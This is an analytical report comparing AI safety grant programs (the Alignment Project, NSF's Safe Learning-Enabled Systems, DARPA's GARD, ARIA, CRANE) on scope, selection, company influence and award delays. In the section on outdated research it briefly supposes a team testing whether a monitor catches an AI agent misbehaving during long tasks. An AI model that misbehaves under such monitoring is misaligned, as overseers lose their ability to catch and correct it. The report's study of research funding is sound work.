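Once a call is public, researchers can relabel their existing work in its terms. A group that builds accurate medical models might call its next project "reliable diagnosis under uncertainty" and change nothing else. Relabeling can be honest and even desirable. A complexity theorist may have old results that help with supervising AI, and AISI wants her to notice the connection. A reviewer can tell the cases apart by deleting the safety vocabulary from a proposal and asking whether any experiment or measurement in it would lose its purpose. If none would, the safety aim has not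 affected the plan.

Questions from CLARA's applicants show where such doubts arise. One applicant asked whether certain probabilistic methods not on the program's list could count as automated reasoning, and DARPA said it would decide case by case. Another asked about making neural networks more efficient to run and easier to understand, and DARPA answered that modifying existing techniques was in scope. Neither applicant was necessarily relabeling work to fit the program, but both answers could allow it.

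CLARA's targets are stricter. The program manager's briefing for applicants, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), requires a first-phase system to tightly combine at least one kind of machine learning with at least one kind of automated reasoning, and to make no more errors than the best existing system. A language model alone would fail, however its developers described it. The weakness is that each team proposes the application, the data and the existing system against which evaluators will judge it. Evaluators check these choices, but teams still have a reason to pick a field where existing systems perform poorly.

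NSF's rule on downstream effects addresses relabeling most directly, and three invented proposals show how well it works. In one, a team wants to build a monitor for a drone that lands by camera. The monitor would detect when the view is unlike anything in the training data and hand control to a simple backup. The team states a maximum crash rate for given wind and visibility and plans test flights. This proposal is clearly in scope because the drone would land no more accurately in ordinary weather, so the added safety can't be a by-product of better standard performance.

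Another team wants to collect ten times as many street photographs to make a pedestrian detector more accurate on a standard test. The proposal is clearly ineligible because the team plans only to raise accuracy, even though a car that misses fewer pedestrians may hit fewer of them.

A proposal to train a diagnostic model on rarer diseases and more varied hospitals is harder to classify. The team hopes to reduce dangerous mistakes with unfamiliar patients, and NSF included safe performance in "unseen domains" in its notions of safety. But the extra training would probably improve ordinary accuracy too, so reviewers would have to decide whether the safety gain is "primarily" a by-product.

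Suppose errors on common cases fall from 10% to 8%, and on unfamiliar cases from 30% to 24%. Both have fallen by a fifth, so the model may just have improved overall. If errors on unfamiliar cases fell to 12% instead, the training would seem to have helped with those cases in particular. The team could strengthen the test by comparing its model with an ordinary one that also gets 8% of common cases wrong. NSF required a validation plan but not this comparison. Reviewers have no results when they read a proposal, so they can at most ask the team to commit to measuring the difference.

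### Safety scores that track general ability

The diagnostic example raises a problem for the whole field, because scores on many tests that researchers present as measures of safety also rise as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this relationship across dozens of language models. It combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical.

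Models' scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with their general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in a conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by that standard the alignment tests were hardly distinct from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present this kind of general improvement as progress on safety.

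The finding is limited to models available in 2024, which developers have since replaced, and the figures may be different for current ones. Both alignment tests measure which answers people like, not whether a system would attempt something harmful. A correlation across many models also doesn't prove that a particular technique adds nothing to safety. According to the study, a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test is good either, since the test may measure nothing useful.

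Still, a funder should not accept a higher score on a safety test as sufficient evidence of safer models. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish a new safety test report its correlation with general capability. The Alignment Project could easily make this a condition of its grants for benchmark design. GARD's ratios already give some protection against counting general improvement as safety progress. If a better model adds five points to accuracy in all four of DARPA's measurements, the additions cancel out and both ratios stay the same. To improve its score, a team has to recover more of the accuracy lost to the attack.

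### Narrow and broad calls

A narrow call keeps money on the subject and lets the funder measure progress. All of GARD's defense teams faced scenarios in a common testbed, so DARPA could compare their results with one another and with its targets. Researchers can also tell from a few pages of the call whether a proposal has a chance.

When a call specifies the problem to study, the funder must guess early which problem will matter. DARPA's February 2019 call for its GARD program focused on images, sound and video, and made text optional. By the program's planned end in late 2023, chatbots had become the best-known use of AI. DARPA let its evaluators add new attacks as researchers published them, but the required inputs and the targets for them dated from 2019.

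A broad call relies less on the funder's foresight. It can attract people who have never thought of themselves as safety researchers, and it suits a field with no settled theory to guide a narrower choice of topics. The organizers of The Alignment Project wrote that they had deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community underrates. A call limited to established problems would mostly have attracted people already working on them.

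When a call defines safety research broadly, reviewers have to decide what is relevant, and they may disagree. The results are also hard to evaluate together. A proof about supervision and an experiment in cognitive science may both be excellent, but no common measure shows which did more for safety or whether the program as a whole succeeded.

The choice between setting numerical targets and leaving the method open should depend mainly on whether a trustworthy measure exists. Accuracy under attack is a reasonable measure of a defense against attacks, so numerical targets suited GARD. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a future AI system will attempt something harmful. A narrow call on that subject would have to use a substitute, and if the substitute tracked general ability, the program would fund more capable models. For now, it is better to specify the question and leave the method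 open, as the Alignment Project does.

A funder can ask each applicant to name in advance a result that would count as failure. It can also set different requirements for different parts of a program, as DARPA did with GARD. Teams building defenses had to meet numerical targets, while teams working on theory had to produce publishable papers and make measurable progress on at least one of several goals, such as finding out what makes a system vulnerable.

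## How projects are chosen

AISI and its partners received more than 800 applications in the Alignment Project's first round and funded 60, or at most 7.5%. At that rate, a small change in the selection procedure could have changed which research got done. NSF leaves much of the selection to outside experts. DARPA and ARIA rely more on a single official with a theory of how to solve the problem, while AISI's own researchers did most of the sorting for the Alignment Project.

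### The Alignment Project

Applicants first completed an eligibility statement confirming what kind of organization they worked for and that they had authority to apply on its behalf. The AI Security Institute (AISI) then checked the organization's legal registration and finances and looked for signs of fraud. AISI and its partners could remove any application that failed these checks.

The expression of interest was short. Applicants had 500 words for the problem and their approach to it, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant earlier papers or other outputs. Research sponsors, the AISI researchers who would later help the shortlisted teams, reviewed these forms against five criteria:

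- **Relevance:** the project fits the fund's aims, and the applicants understand the problem.
- **Feasibility:** the team can reach its goals with the time and money it asks for.
- **Innovation:** the work goes beyond a small improvement on what exists.
- **Actionability:** the project will produce something tangible and get it to people who can use it.
- **Team:** the researchers have the expertise and track record, and their budget is reasonable.

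A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so one that was strong on four could still fail on the fifth. A proposal with an independent 80% chance of passing each criterion would have a 33% chance of passing them all. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also told applicants that it would judge the forms "holistically" and that clear relevance, feasibility and practical impact would help most. Reviewers could do both by applying a minimum standard first and then ranking the proposals that passed, but AISI gave applicants no pass mark.

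AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight. Each shortlisted team could work for up to four weeks with a research sponsor, who could question the method, point out risks, help match the budget to the work and check the final draft. According to AISI, its staff also helped teams refine their "theory of change", their account of how the research would lead to safer AI.

AISI then kept sponsors off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, and a moderation board considered them before the final decisions. AISI funded 59% of the shortlist.

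### Where most applicants lost

The sponsors first rejected about 700 proposals, each based on a form with at most 1,200 words of argument. The independent panel then rejected 41 more. Keeping sponsors off the panel therefore protected applicants only in the second stage, when their chances were already good.

AISI had planned to finish the first stage in about a week. 800 full-length forms come to nearly a million words. If 20 researchers had shared them, with two readers per form, each researcher would have had 80 to score alongside any other duties. That may be enough time to spot clearly off-topic proposals, but is less likely to be enough to assess an unfamiliar argument from complexity theory.

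There is still a good case for the short form, because it saves applicants a lot of work. If an expression of interest takes two days to write and a full proposal takes 15, the two-stage process would have taken applicants about 3,100 working days. Full proposals from all 800 would have taken 12,000 days, most of them wasted.

AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, though they may revise a proposal and submit it to a later round. Withholding feedback saves time, but if a team loses because a reviewer misread its proof, neither the team nor AISI will find out.

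The sponsors' help also has a drawback. A sponsor who likes an idea may put more work into it, and the panel then sees a better proposal without knowing how much of the improvement came from AISI. If this happened often, a team's chances would depend on which sponsor it got. AISI could check by comparing success rates across sponsors, and it could show the panel the original expression of interest beside the final version. Ending the help altogether would be a mistake, because AISI wants to attract newcomers, and a mathematician who has never written about AI safety needs the help more than an established safety group does.

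The criteria on feasibility and track record, by contrast, favor topics that are already well studied. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary projects on AI-driven news systems. One researcher studies a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. The other studies a language with few speakers and no existing dataset. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always do so, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. Alignment research has the same difficulty, since many of its central questions have no agreed measures.

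AISI funded people from outside the field, including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives shape behavior. Their funding shows that a record in another subject can count, though both are eminent economists and AISI picked them as one of three examples to publicize. AISI said that career changers with little research experience were less likely to be approved without evidence of successful work in the field.

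Applications came from 42 countries, but the 60 funded projects come from only eight, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Chance explains part of this difference. At a 7.5% success rate, a country with five applications has about a two-in-three chance of winning nothing, even if reviewers treat every country alike. A bias towards familiar universities could also contribute, but AISI would have to publish the number of applications from each country before anyone could check.

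Much less is public about how AISI chose projects for its two earlier schemes. AISI announced 20 winners of the Systemic Safety Grants but not the number of applicants, so the success rate is unknown. The Challenge Fund's success rate is also unknown. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes a £5 million program with a maximum of £200,000 per project, which would pay for at least 25 projects if AISI spent it all. Some of the 800 applications to the Alignment Project were probably second attempts by teams that one of these schemes had rejected.

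### NSF's outside reviewers

For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF asked applicants for a full proposal, without a preliminary one, with a project description of up to 15 pages. A program officer, a scientist on NSF's staff, usually asks three to ten outside experts to review each proposal that meets the rules. Applicants may suggest reviewers or name people they would rather avoid, but the officer decides whom to ask.

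Reviewers judge every NSF proposal on its intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. A proposal has to do well on both. Reviewers also consider whether the idea is original, whether the plan includes a way to measure success, and whether the team has the skills and resources to carry it out.

In this call, reviewers also judged each of the four sections that NSF required in every proposal. A proposal with a strong method but a weak validation plan would therefore have lost marks for the plan itself. AISI's criteria have no equivalent, though a reviewer could raise the same weakness under feasibility.

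The reviewers only advise the program officer, who weighs their views and makes a recommendation to a division director. Even after the director agrees, only a grants officer can commit the money. NSF then sends every applicant the full reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision. A rejected team can use these to fix a flaw or to see that a reviewer misunderstood the idea.

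Expert panels are good at catching mistakes, but they tend to favor proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on a five-point scale. A careful extension of known work gets 4, 4 and 4. A strange idea gets 5, 5 and 1, because one reviewer is sure it can't work. The careful proposal wins with an average of 4 to the other's 3.7, even though two of the three reviewers scored the strange one higher.

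The NSF program officer doesn't have to follow the average review score, so she can fund a proposal that one reviewer scored very low. If she never does, the program will fill up with competent projects that resemble what the same groups have already published. NSF could check for this by counting how many funded proposals had one very low score, but outsiders can't because NSF keeps the reviews confidential.

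### Officials who place bets

A DARPA competition usually begins with an abstract, a short summary of a team's idea. DARPA replies by encouraging or discouraging a full proposal, though a discouraged team can normally submit one anyway. Government evaluators assess each proposal against the criteria in the call rather than against the other proposals, because the teams propose different kinds of work. The program manager recommends which teams to fund.

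The program manager has usually designed the program too, which gives her much more influence than an NSF program officer. She can back an approach that most of the field thinks is wrong, or choose teams whose work fits together. For GARD, DARPA needed people to work on theory, others to build defenses and a separate group to test those defenses. A panel that picked the ten best proposals might have funded only teams building defenses.

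ARIA gives its programme directors similarly wide discretion. The director of Safeguarded AI could base the whole programme on formal models and proofs without a review panel's agreement, which few panels would have given.

Projects chosen this way can all fail for the same reason. If it turns out to be impossible to write good enough models of the world, many of the Safeguarded AI projects will lose much of their value, however well each team worked. This kind of failure is hard to spot early because every team can meet its milestones without testing the shared assumption. A funder can guard against it by asking the official to write down at the start what evidence would change her mind, and by paying at least one team to look for it.

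Discretion also lets a funder respond to the applications it receives. ARIA's *AI Scientist* describes a separate call for AI systems that plan and run experiments. The call drew 245 applications, and ARIA responded by doubling the budget and funding 12 projects. The original budget would have covered about six at the same average cost. Even after the increase, ARIA funded 4.9% of applications, a lower share than the Alignment Project did.

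### Whether companies influence the choice

OpenAI denied that its gift to the Alignment Project influences selection, saying the money would only increase the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund could support in the current round.

The guidance AISI had given applicants seems to suggest the opposite. It allowed each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and AISI would then base its final decisions on the reviews. In its answers to applicants' questions, AISI repeated that some funders might apply additional scoring methods.

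Both statements could be true. AISI wrote the guidance in 2025, before OpenAI joined, and planned to finish choosing projects that November. Business Today dates OpenAI's statement to 19 February 2026. If AISI had already ranked the proposals when OpenAI committed its money, OpenAI had no proposals left to score. However, companies often negotiate a gift for months before announcing it, and AISI may have finished later than planned.

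It also matters who picked the "already-vetted" projects that OpenAI's gift funded. Suppose 70 proposals were good enough to fund and the other partners' money covered 48 of them. If OpenAI's gift paid for the next 12 on AISI's list, the company had no say in the selection. If OpenAI chose 12 from the remaining 22, every project would still have passed expert review, but the company could have left out any that might embarrass it.

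OpenAI's assurance covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already in the coalition when AISI wrote the guidance, so they were allowed to score applications from the start. There are innocent reasons for such a rule. An investor must decide whether to buy a stake in a start-up, a charity may be able to fund only certain purposes, and a cloud company may need to check that a request for computing makes sense. None of these requires a company to score a university's proposal to study flaws in that company's models.

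A company with a right to review applications could also have a right to read them. It might then see unpublished ideas from academics it never funds, some of whom may be working on weaknesses in its products. Applicants agreed to let AISI and its partners process the data in the form, but they also needed to know which partners would read the research plan.

AISI could settle most of this by publishing, for the first round, which funders scored applications, whether any score changed a decision, which funder paid for each project, and whether AISI had finalized its ranking before OpenAI committed its money. If no company scored applications, AISI could say so and remove the permission to score them from future guidance.

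NSF had a clearer rule in 2023. NSF stated in its call for proposals that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures would "only observe the review process" and that NSF would make the award decisions. The partners could read the proposals, summaries of panel discussions and the reviews without reviewers' names. That is still considerable access, and reviewers who hope for a grant from Open Philanthropy might be careful about what they say in front of its staff. But applicants knew about the arrangement before they applied.

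Advisers' links to applicants can also create conflicts of interest. UK AISI lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's direction and research focus, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, is one of the 60 grantees. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and there is no evidence that Bengio had any part in LawZero's award. In a small field, a funder that excluded every organization linked to an adviser would lose either good advisers or good applicants, so it is better to publish who stepped aside from which decision.

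### When software rejects proposals

In 2026 a British cybersecurity network called CRANE, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment, tried a faster way to narrow down applications. Oxford's computer science department leads the network, which has £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. The council is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), one of the Alignment Project's backers. CRANE offered up to £50,000 each for short pilot projects. The topics included protecting AI training from tampering and keeping people in control when they work with AI tools, so some CRANE applicants might also apply to AISI.

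CRANE (2026) told applicants that reviewers from its membership would assess the proposals. A panel would then rank them by quality, consider the balance of topics and settle ties in favor of early-career researchers. CRANE said it might use AI tools "in initial assessment", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and panel members would make the final ranking decisions.

The software rejected half of the applications before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After academics objected, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

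CRANE could argue that its warning covered what it did, but most applicants would have read the whole passage as a promise that a person would look at their work. The half that lost in the initial assessment never reached the panel that was supposed to make the final ranking decision, and no reviewer wrote a review of them that they could be held accountable for.

The reassessment could show how well the software screened proposals, provided the new reviewers don't know which ones it had rejected. If its choices were no better than chance, about half of the winners should come from the rejected half. If nearly all the winners come from the half it kept, the software would have saved the reviewers a lot of reading with little loss of quality, though applicants would still have had reason to complain.

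Some evidence suggests that AI can review research well. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of draft papers with reviews by a version of Anthropic's Claude. Former journal editors preferred the AI review in 87% of their comparisons, and a second AI model preferred it every time. However, the editors looked at only ten pairs of reviews, and the study had not yet been peer reviewed. CRANE's task is also harder to check, and an applicant can't ignore a bad rejection the way an author can ignore a bad comment on a draft.

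King and Worthington also warn that AI tends to favor conventional ideas and could make research more uniform. That would be a particular problem for the Alignment Project, which set out to find approaches that the field underrates. An AI reviewer could favor low-risk proposals just as a panel does, but with no program officer to overrule it.

UKRI is moving more slowly than CRANE did. In September 2026 it announced eight measures to handle rising application numbers. It will start its use of AI with a trial on past applications, comparing the software's conclusions with people's decisions. KMi, a research institute at the Open University, has about £200,000 from UKRI for a related project with access to funded and unfunded applications. Its researchers planned to test AI in four roles, including rejecting weak proposals and acting as a third reviewer, according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant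 to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*.

Testing the software on past applications puts nobody's grant at risk, but it measures agreement with earlier panels, which made mistakes. Software that copied a panel's dislike of unusual ideas would score very well. A better test would include proposals that UKRI rejected but another funder later supported, since researchers could then see how the work turned out.

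### Other ways to handle too many applications

Funders can also limit how many applications arrive. The programs with published rules differ widely on this.

| Program | First document judged on its merits | Limit on applications |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Form with up to 1,200 words of argument | None, if each proposal is distinct |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Project description of up to 15 pages | One per researcher at each deadline |
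| CRANE | Proposal of up to 1,500 to 4,000 words, depending on the grant | One as leader, two in total |

Application limits on individuals are simple and fairly mild, because each researcher can still submit her best idea. UKRI plans to make more use of limits on institutions, which force a university to choose among its own staff. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites two hazards identified by an earlier review for UKRI: selection work moves from the funder to the universities, and some universities may be worse at it. For AI safety, a university might well prefer its established computer scientists to an economist with an unusual idea about supervising AI.

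UKRI also plans to use more distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. This would be awkward in a field as small as alignment, where applicants may be reviewing their closest competitors and have a reason to mark them down.

UKRI's measures also include a trial in which its own staff reject weak applications before outside review. AISI has already done something similar, when its researchers cut 800 forms to 101. They rejected a larger share of applicants than CRANE's software did, and both funds rejected these applicants before an independent reviewer had seen their work. Unlike the software, AISI's specialists could recognize an unusual argument and explain a decision if asked.

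Both kinds of triage need a check on the proposals they reject. Outside reviewers could read a random 50 of AISI's 700 or so rejected forms without knowing the original scores. If one in 20 of the rejected forms deserved shortlisting, the reviewers would expect to find two or three in the sample. If they found ten, AISI would probably be losing more good proposals at the first stage than it was sending to the second. Fifty forms come to about 60,000 words, which one person could read in a few days.

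## How long it takes from call to award

AISI first advertised the Systemic Safety Grants as "fast grants" in May 2024, but nobody could apply until October. The Alignment Project opened on the day it launched and then took more than five months to name its winners. Each program was quick at one stage and slow at another, so it helps to split the wait into four periods:

- **Preparation** runs from the first announcement to the day applications open.
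- **Application** runs from opening to the deadline.
- **Decision** runs from the deadline until the funder tells applicants the result.
- **Payment** runs from the decision until the first money reaches the research team.

A funder should keep preparation, decision and payment short, but a longer application period can help people who still have to find collaborators or learn a new subject. The decision period is hard to measure from outside because funders often tell applicants before announcing their decisions publicly. The date of the public announcement therefore gives only an upper limit on its length.

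### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with a deadline of 10 September, which gave applicants 42 days, mostly during the summer holidays. It held a webinar on 11 August and stopped taking questions two days later, four weeks before the deadline. That was a tight schedule for a fund meant to attract people who had never worked on alignment.

The AI Security Institute planned to announce its shortlist on 17 September, receive full applications by 15 October and give its decisions between 5 and 19 November. The decision period would have lasted 56 to 70 days, including 28 days for shortlisted teams to write their full applications and four to six weeks for reading and deciding.

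The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 205 days after the launch, 163 days after the deadline and 93 days after the last planned date for decisions. If the shortlisted teams used their full 28 days to write, assessment and anything else that delayed the announcement took up to 135 days, compared with at most 42 in the plan.

The successful teams may have learned of their awards before the public did. AISI had promised to notify shortlisted applicants once the final assessment was complete, but the government's announcement doesn't give that date. It describes the day as one that "sees the first Alignment Project grants awarded", which suggests that the formal awards were new, but a team could have received an informal offer weeks earlier and begun to recruit. The decision therefore took at most 163 days, and AISI could show exactly how long by publishing the date of its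 offers.

UK AISI's *How to apply* set 5 November as the date for sending funding agreements. Teams had a week to sign and had to start within two weeks of signing. Since AISI pays monthly in arrears, the first payment would have arrived about 51 days after the agreements went out, just after Christmas. If they went out on 20 February instead, the same schedule would put the first payment in mid-April 2026, seven months after the deadline.

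### The earlier British schemes

When AISI advertised the Systemic Safety Grants on 22 May 2024, it said applications would follow "in due course". They opened on 15 October, 146 days later. Britain changed government in the meantime, which may explain part of the gap. Applicants then had 42 days to apply, the same as for the Alignment Project.

The UK government planned to confirm the winners at the end of January 2025, 66 days after the 26 November deadline, and to award the grants in February. AISI published the list of winners by April, and no earlier than February, when it adopted the name used on the list. It therefore published the list between 67 and 155 days after the deadline, and between eight and just over eleven months after the first advertisement for fast grants.

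Two parts of UKRI ran the review for this scheme. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. At most 6.7% of applicants won a grant. Even assuming the latest possible date for the results, they came slightly sooner after the deadline than those of the Alignment Project, which used AISI's own staff for its first cut. This suggests that outside review doesn't have to make a competition slower, but the comparison is rough because the Alignment Project had more than twice as many applications.

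The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with no closing date. AISI promised to shortlist within two to four weeks, allowed about two weeks for the full application, and promised a decision within four weeks after that. A successful applicant should wait about ten weeks at most, then start within two weeks of signing the agreement. AISI gave no award dates to compare with these promises, so they show only what it intended.

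Accepting applications all year means researchers don't have to wait for the next round. It also makes selection harder, because AISI can't compare every proposal at once. If it spends freely in spring, it may have to turn down a better project in autumn.

AISI planned to decide within about ten weeks in all three schemes. The Alignment Project is the only one with an exact date for its public result, and that announcement took 23 weeks. A university planning around an AISI grant would be wise to allow for the longer period, especially if it must pay staff while it waits.

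### NSF and DARPA

NSF posted its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems on 27 February 2023, with a first deadline of 26 May. Applicants had 88 days, about twice as long as AISI gave. They needed more time because NSF asked for a full proposal from the start, while AISI asked for a short form.

NSF announced the 11 first-round awards on 31 October 2023, 158 days after the deadline. It aims to tell applicants their results within six months. It counts from the deadline, or from the date the proposal arrives if that is later, until a division director acts on the program officer's recommendation. The public announcement came 26 days before the six months were up, so NSF met its aim for these projects.

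The six months do not include the last step, in which NSF's grants office reviews a project's finances and compliance with policy. A researcher who hires someone before a grants officer signs does so at her own risk. One first-round project, described in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, started on 1 December 2023, 31 days after the announcement and 189 days after the deadline.

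The second round may have moved more slowly. Its deadline was 16 January 2024, and the University of Illinois announced one $800,000 award 244 days later, on 16 September, in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024). Another project, listed in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, started on 1 October, 259 days after the deadline. NSF could have decided on both well before those dates, and two projects are too few to tell how long the whole round took.

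The gap between rounds can delay a project more than a slow decision does. Suppose a researcher had an idea on 27 May 2023, the day after NSF's first deadline. She would have waited nearly eight months for the next one. If her project had then started on 1 October 2024, she would have waited 16 months in total, even though NSF might have met its six-month aim. NSF held no further rounds and archived the program. Researchers who missed the Alignment Project's deadline are in a similar position, now that AISI considers a second round in 2026 unlikely.

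GARD's planned dates give a rough figure for DARPA. Teams had to start in late 2019, eight to ten months after the February call, to finish 48 months of work by late 2023, though some may have started later than planned. NSF's first round took about nine months from the call to the start of the Augusta project.

### The programs compared

NSF, a long-established funder of basic research, took 158 days from deadline to announcement, and AISI's Alignment Project took 163. Applicants to the Alignment Project spent part of that time writing full proposals. Still, AISI had presented its subject as urgent and had planned to decide in less than half the time it took.

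Private funders are not always faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* gives the 2026 timetable for OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised results by 25 July, up to 83 days later, for a start on 14 September. A fellowship supports individuals and should need less checking than a £1 million grant to a university. OpenAI still allowed more time than AISI had planned for the Alignment Project, which suggests that AISI's plan was optimistic.

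In the table, a dash marks a date that is unconfirmed.

| Program | Preparation | Application | Decision | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 146 days (22 May to 15 October 2024) | 42 days (to 26 November 2024) | 66 days planned; result public after 67 to 155 | Awards planned for February 2025 |
| Challenge Fund | None (opened 5 March 2025) | No deadline | Up to 10 weeks promised | Start within 2 weeks of signing |
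| Alignment Project | None (opened 30 July 2025) | 42 days (to 10 September 2025) | 56 to 70 days planned; result public after 163 (20 February 2026) | About 51 days planned |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | None (opened 27 February 2023) | 88 days (to 26 May 2023) | Result public after 158 days (31 October 2023) | One project started 31 days after the announcement |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, second round | None (same call) | 323 days (to 16 January 2024) | One award public after 244 days | Another project started 259 days after the deadline |
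| GARD | — | Call issued February 2019 | — | Start planned for late 2019 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | — | To 3 May 2026 | Up to 83 days promised | Start planned 51 days after results |

### Causes of delay

The most obvious cause of delay is the number of applications, since AISI had allowed only a week for the Alignment Project's initial screening. Steps that have little to do with the quality of the research can also slow a funder down.

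One of these is due diligence. AISI scheduled its checks on applicants' registration and finances before its researchers judged the proposals. Thorough checks at that stage would have required a lot of work on hundreds of organizations that AISI was about to reject.

NSF's grants office checks finances only for proposals recommended for funding. This saves work, but a project can fail the financial check after experts have spent months reviewing it. A funder could do better by confirming every applicant's registration number at the start and leaving the full financial check until it has a shortlist. AISI's 101 shortlisted teams had four weeks to write their full applications, and officials could have checked the teams' finances during that time without delaying anyone.

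Legal agreements also cause delays. UK AISI publishes its standard funding agreement in advance and refuses to negotiate it, which should save weeks of correspondence. A university's lawyers can read the terms before the researcher applies. They need to, because UK AISI gave successful teams only one week to sign, though its separate guidance document gave them two. The ban on negotiation applies only to projects that UK AISI and its parent department fund. Other members of the coalition may set their own terms, so a team funded by a company or a foundation could still have to negotiate.

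NSF warns that proposals from new awardees, and large or complex proposals, may take longer to process. A funder that wants to support organizations it has never worked with, as AISI does, should plan for some delay.

Summits may also have affected the British dates. The government announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the Seoul summit, months before the scheme opened for applications. It announced the Alignment Project's winners on the closing day of the AI Impact Summit in India. Because a summit's date is fixed, a minister who wants something to announce there may have to announce a scheme before it is ready or delay results that are already available. There is no proof that AISI had its results ready before the India summit. If it did, it could have avoided most of the harm from the delay by telling the teams privately at once, and the minister could still have announced the winners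 at the summit.

### Which research goes out of date

When the Alignment Project launched, AISI's Geoffrey Irving told Transformer that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". One measure of that pace is the length of task that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that the systems complete 80% of the time. At that rate, a one-hour limit at the Alignment Project's deadline would rise to nearly two and a half hours by the award announcement 163 days later.

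The wait matters most for experiments on particular models. Suppose a team applies in September to study whether a monitor can catch an AI agent misbehaving during one-hour tasks. By February, the tasks worth studying are longer, and the monitor may have to follow many more steps. The team can still do the study it proposed, but the results will be less useful to anyone running the newest systems.

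If the team's project takes a year after the award, 528 days will have passed between the deadline and the final result. That is about four doublings, so the tasks would be around 17 times as long as when the team applied. If AISI had decided in 70 days, as planned, they would still be about 11 times as long, because most of the growth happens while the research is under way. A faster decision helps, and so does an agreement that lets the team switch to newer models without asking for a new grant.

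These figures depend on the trend continuing. They also measure only the length of tasks, and a finding can remain useful even when systems can work for longer. For example, a weakness in how companies train models may persist through many generations.

The funded projects differ widely in how quickly their results will become outdated. Among the Systemic Safety Grants, an Oxford team is evaluating the safety of AI agents that operate computers, and its results will apply mainly to the kind of agent it tests. Carl Macrae at Nottingham is developing ways for organizations to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. His work depends more on how people report and discuss mistakes, which changes slowly.

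A single project can also contain both kinds of work. At Illinois, Han Zhao and Tong Zhang are designing ways for software to measure inconsistency and false statements in a language model's output. The error rates they find for a 2024 model will soon be outdated, but if the mathematics behind the measures is sound, other researchers can apply it to later models.

Theory usually stays relevant longest. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who won a first-round NSF award, want a precise account of which data help a system learn most about safety. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) gives Matni's example of a four-legged robot that learns little from walking on flat ground and much more from slipping on a patch of oil. A correct theory of that difference would also hold for next year's robots, just as a proof that one method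 of supervising AI can't work would also hold for next year's AI systems.

Delay can still seriously damage theoretical work. A proof may arrive after companies have released the systems it concerns. The team may also lose people. If a university needs the grant to employ a mathematician beyond December and the offer comes in February, she may have taken another job by then, and replacing her could take months.

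### UKRI's plan to halve processing times

In September 2026 UKRI announced that it aims to cut grant processing time by at least 50% by 2031, using automation and the expertise of its staff. Its eight reform measures take effect from October 2026.

Early rejection by UKRI's staff and review by fellow applicants should both shorten the decision period directly. UKRI is working on early rejection with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland. Its trials of review by applicants have been promising, and it is working on that method with funders in the United States, Germany and Canada.

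Limits on how many applications a university may submit could shorten UKRI's official processing time without getting money to researchers any sooner. If a researcher spent two months in her university's own contest before the deadline and UKRI then decided one month faster, she would wait a month longer overall.

UKRI also intends to concentrate its funding for government priorities on larger and longer grants. Fewer competitions mean less paperwork, and a team with several years of funding can respond to a new model without applying again. But newcomers get fewer chances, and a mistaken choice ties up more money for longer.

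The remaining measures will have mixed effects on speed. Programme directors will be able to choose an assessment method for each call, so a call for small, urgent AI safety projects could use a short form and a quick panel. Interviews for higher-risk awards will add a step. A trial of weighted scoring, meant to balance excellence against a call's strategic aims, has no obvious effect on speed. UKRI is testing AI-assisted assessment only on past applications, so for now it can't speed up current competitions.

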